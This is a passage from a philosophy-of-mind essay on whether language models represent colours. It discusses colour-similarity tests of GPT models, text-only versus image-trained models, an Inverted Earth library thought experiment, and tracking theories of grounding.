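| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| CIELAB colour space | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| Red, green and blue screen values | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

Guessing would pair about 1 per cent of the colours correctly. The table shows that a high correlation does not guarantee correct pairing, since CIELAB correlates with human judgments almost as well as GPT-4 does, but its distances do not identify the individual colours. GPT-4 also cannot have succeeded by a simple calculation from the screen values in the codes, because those values did badly on the same test.

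*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4, unlike GPT-3.5, was trained on images as well as text. The clearest match in the table therefore doesn't show what a model can learn from text alone.

### Text-only and image-trained models

Xu and colleagues compared two text-only models, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM, with two image-trained successors, GPT-4 and Gemini. The models rated about 4,400 words on 18 scales, such as how pleasant a thing is, how much people experience it by smell, and how much they experience it through hand actions. On the non-sensory scales, models agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with one another in 16 of 28 comparisons. They did so in 4 of 24 comparisons on the sensory scales, all four by GPT-4, and in 2 of 20 on the scales for bodily action.

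The more closely a scale was related to vision, the more GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5. This relationship accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in improvement across scales. The figure was 26 per cent for Gemini and PaLM. Training on images is a plausible cause, but the companies have not released enough detail to separate its effect from that of other changes in training. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, welcome the study as a way to distinguish what language contributes to concepts from what the senses contribute.

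The ratings measure something narrower than knowledge of sensible qualities. A model could correctly answer that people experience roses largely by smell without representing anything about how roses smell. More training on ratings can also improve the score without adding sensory input. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of English words. This raised the correlation between the model's arrangement of words and people's arrangement from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the correlation for English words to 0.58, but training on a question-and-answer version of the task helped much less. On the function definition, the states that this training favoured would have the function of matching people's ratings rather than tracking smells.

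Text-only models may also contain more visual structure than a direct question reveals. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave captions to Qwen3, a text-only model, and the matching pictures to a network trained only on images. They then checked how many of each caption's nearest neighbours in Qwen3 were also neighbours of the matching picture in the image network. Asking Qwen3 to imagine seeing the scene, and letting it write a continuation, increased the overlap. For example, the neighbours of a caption naming a Thai-style fried rice included a lizard and a cultural centre without this cue, and other dishes with it.

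Adding random visual words to the captions reduced the overlap, so the description had to suit the scene. The same cue raised another Qwen3 model's score on yes-or-no questions about captioned pictures from 64.8 to 67.1. The effect is real but small, and it came from generating more description. It concerns similarity between scenes and provides little evidence about particular shades.

A model with access to pixels may still not arrange colours as people do. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) had models judge the similarity of 360 photographs of rocks, and looked for the dimensions that people use. Four models that take both images and text had correlations with people above 0.9 on lightness, but between 0.32 and 0.75 on the difference between reddish and greenish hues. A network trained only to classify images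 scored about zero on hue. GPT-4o had the lowest hue score of the four, but it rose to 0.80 when the researchers allowed two extra dimensions, so its judgements did contain the hue information, spread across more dimensions.

Results also depend on the task. CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, did badly on the hues of rocks. But in Wickramanayaka and Oizumi's comparison of sixteen networks, described in *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026), CLIP came closest to people's detailed judgments of colour similarity. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) tested 162 models of CLIP's general kind on the colours that people associate with 100 words. In every family of models, a substantial share of the errors were well above the level expected from disagreement among people.

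### One library, two planets

Suppose that a text-only model matched human colour similarities perfectly. To see what this would mean on a simple tracking theory, imagine a library on Inverted Earth, where ripe tomatoes are green and people call them "red". Apart from works on optics, its books could match ours letter for letter. A model trained on them could have exactly the same parameters as one trained on ours, and would match human similarities equally well.

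If a causal chain through writers is enough for tracking colours, W represents red in our model and green in theirs. Otherwise, W represents neither colour in either model. The match is the same in every case, so it does not determine which colour W represents, or whether it represents one at all. Chalmers gives a parallel case about water, in which two physically identical thinker/talkers refer to different liquids because they belong to different communities.

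*Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) suggests looking for measurable differences between text-only models and models with sensory input. If there are none, it argues, there is little basis for claiming that grounding matters to the questions at hand. This test is reasonable when the question is how well a model predicts human behaviour. But a tracking theorist is asking what a model represents, and expects that two systems with no internal difference could still represent different things.

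Similarity structure matters more on theories that give the brain's own organisation a role, but it is not enough on those theories either. A printed table of people's similarity ratings would match human colour space exactly, yet nobody thinks the table is aware of colours. Dalbey and Saad require a state to track some general property, such as being coloured, before its structure can select a particular shade. If W tracks descriptions of things in general, its place among the model's other states would select a kind of description rather than a shade. On Berger's theory, a quality space starts from what a creature can tell apart by perception, and a text-only model can tell apart only pieces of words in its input.

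On Pautz's view, a language model's lack of a link to tomatoes would not by itself rule out an experience of red. But the same pattern of distances might fit tastes or sounds as well as colours, and it might also occur without any experience.

Abdou and colleagues and Wang and colleagues compared vectors inside the networks, while Kawakita and colleagues and Xu and colleagues compared answers. A model could give human-like answers about colours even if the distances between its internal states were quite different. The 91.4 per cent match is therefore weaker evidence about internal structure than it first appears.

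### When the model also takes images

Leading models now process images as well as text. For a covariation theorist, this is a bigger change than any improvement in similarity scores. When a model receives a photograph of a tomato, the tomato's reflectance affects the model's states through a camera, without a writer choosing a word for the colour. Kawakita and colleagues also showed coloured patches to a version of GPT-4 that takes images, and its similarity judgements matched people's slightly less well than GPT-4's did with colour codes. This is unsurprising on a tracking theory, because an image can give a state a new content without making its similarities to other states more human.

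Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, however, that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. Images are not sufficient because a network trained on them could learn to represent only patterns of pixels. Its training has to favour internal states because they carry information about things beyond the picture. The two think recent robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, are better candidates because their training connects camera input with whether an action succeeds.

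Many image-trained models raise a further problem because they place words and pictures in a shared space of vectors. Suppose an internal state W occurs both when the model receives a photograph of a ripe tomato and when it reads the word "red". On a simple covariation theory, W then represents something like "a red surface or a description of one", which resembles the worry that Joan's state represents "a cat or a small fox". A theorist could say that pictures fix W's content and that words merely trigger it, as reading about tomatoes can make us think of red. But W would then be more like a thought than an experience, and the theorist would have to look for any experience in earlier states that only images cause, which are also the states most likely to track pixels.

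Chalmers thinks that if image-trained models can have sensory experiences, they might fully grasp the concept of redness, which a text-only model could not. But he doesn't think processing image files shows that they have such experiences, since having them depends partly on whether the models are conscious.
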